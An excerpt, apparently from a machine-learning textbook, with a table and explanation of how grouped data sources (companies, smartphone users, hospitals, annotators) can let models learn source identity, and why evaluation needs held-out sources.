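| Source | Number in the data | Examples per source | Does the source alone predict the target? | Will the model meet new sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in DEC | 90 | 20 | Partly | Only if the forecaster covers new companies |
| People with smartphones | 30 | 343 on average | No | Yes |
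| Hospitals in pneumonia training | 2 | 42,396 and 112,120 | Strongly | Yes, if other hospitals use it |
| OpenBookQA annotators | 84 | 65 on average | Probably very little | Yes, once the public asks the questions |

The more outcomes vary within a source, the more examples it takes to learn that source's usual outcome. In the Parkinson's example, a person's diagnosis is the same in every recording, so one labelled recording is enough. In DEC, a company's average should beat the overall average once it includes about four past calls. Each hospital in the pneumonia study had tens of thousands of images, far more than a network needs to learn that hospital's pneumonia rate.

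A test needs several new sources to measure how much performance varies between them. Zech and colleagues had only one outside hospital, so they couldn't measure this variation. DEC has enough companies to hold out different groups in turn and compare performance across them.

Recognising people from the training set does not help a diagnostic tool, because its future patients are new. Poor results on those patients would eventually reveal the problem, but a volatility predictor that is repeatedly applied to the same companies could continue to seem accurate until one of them changed.
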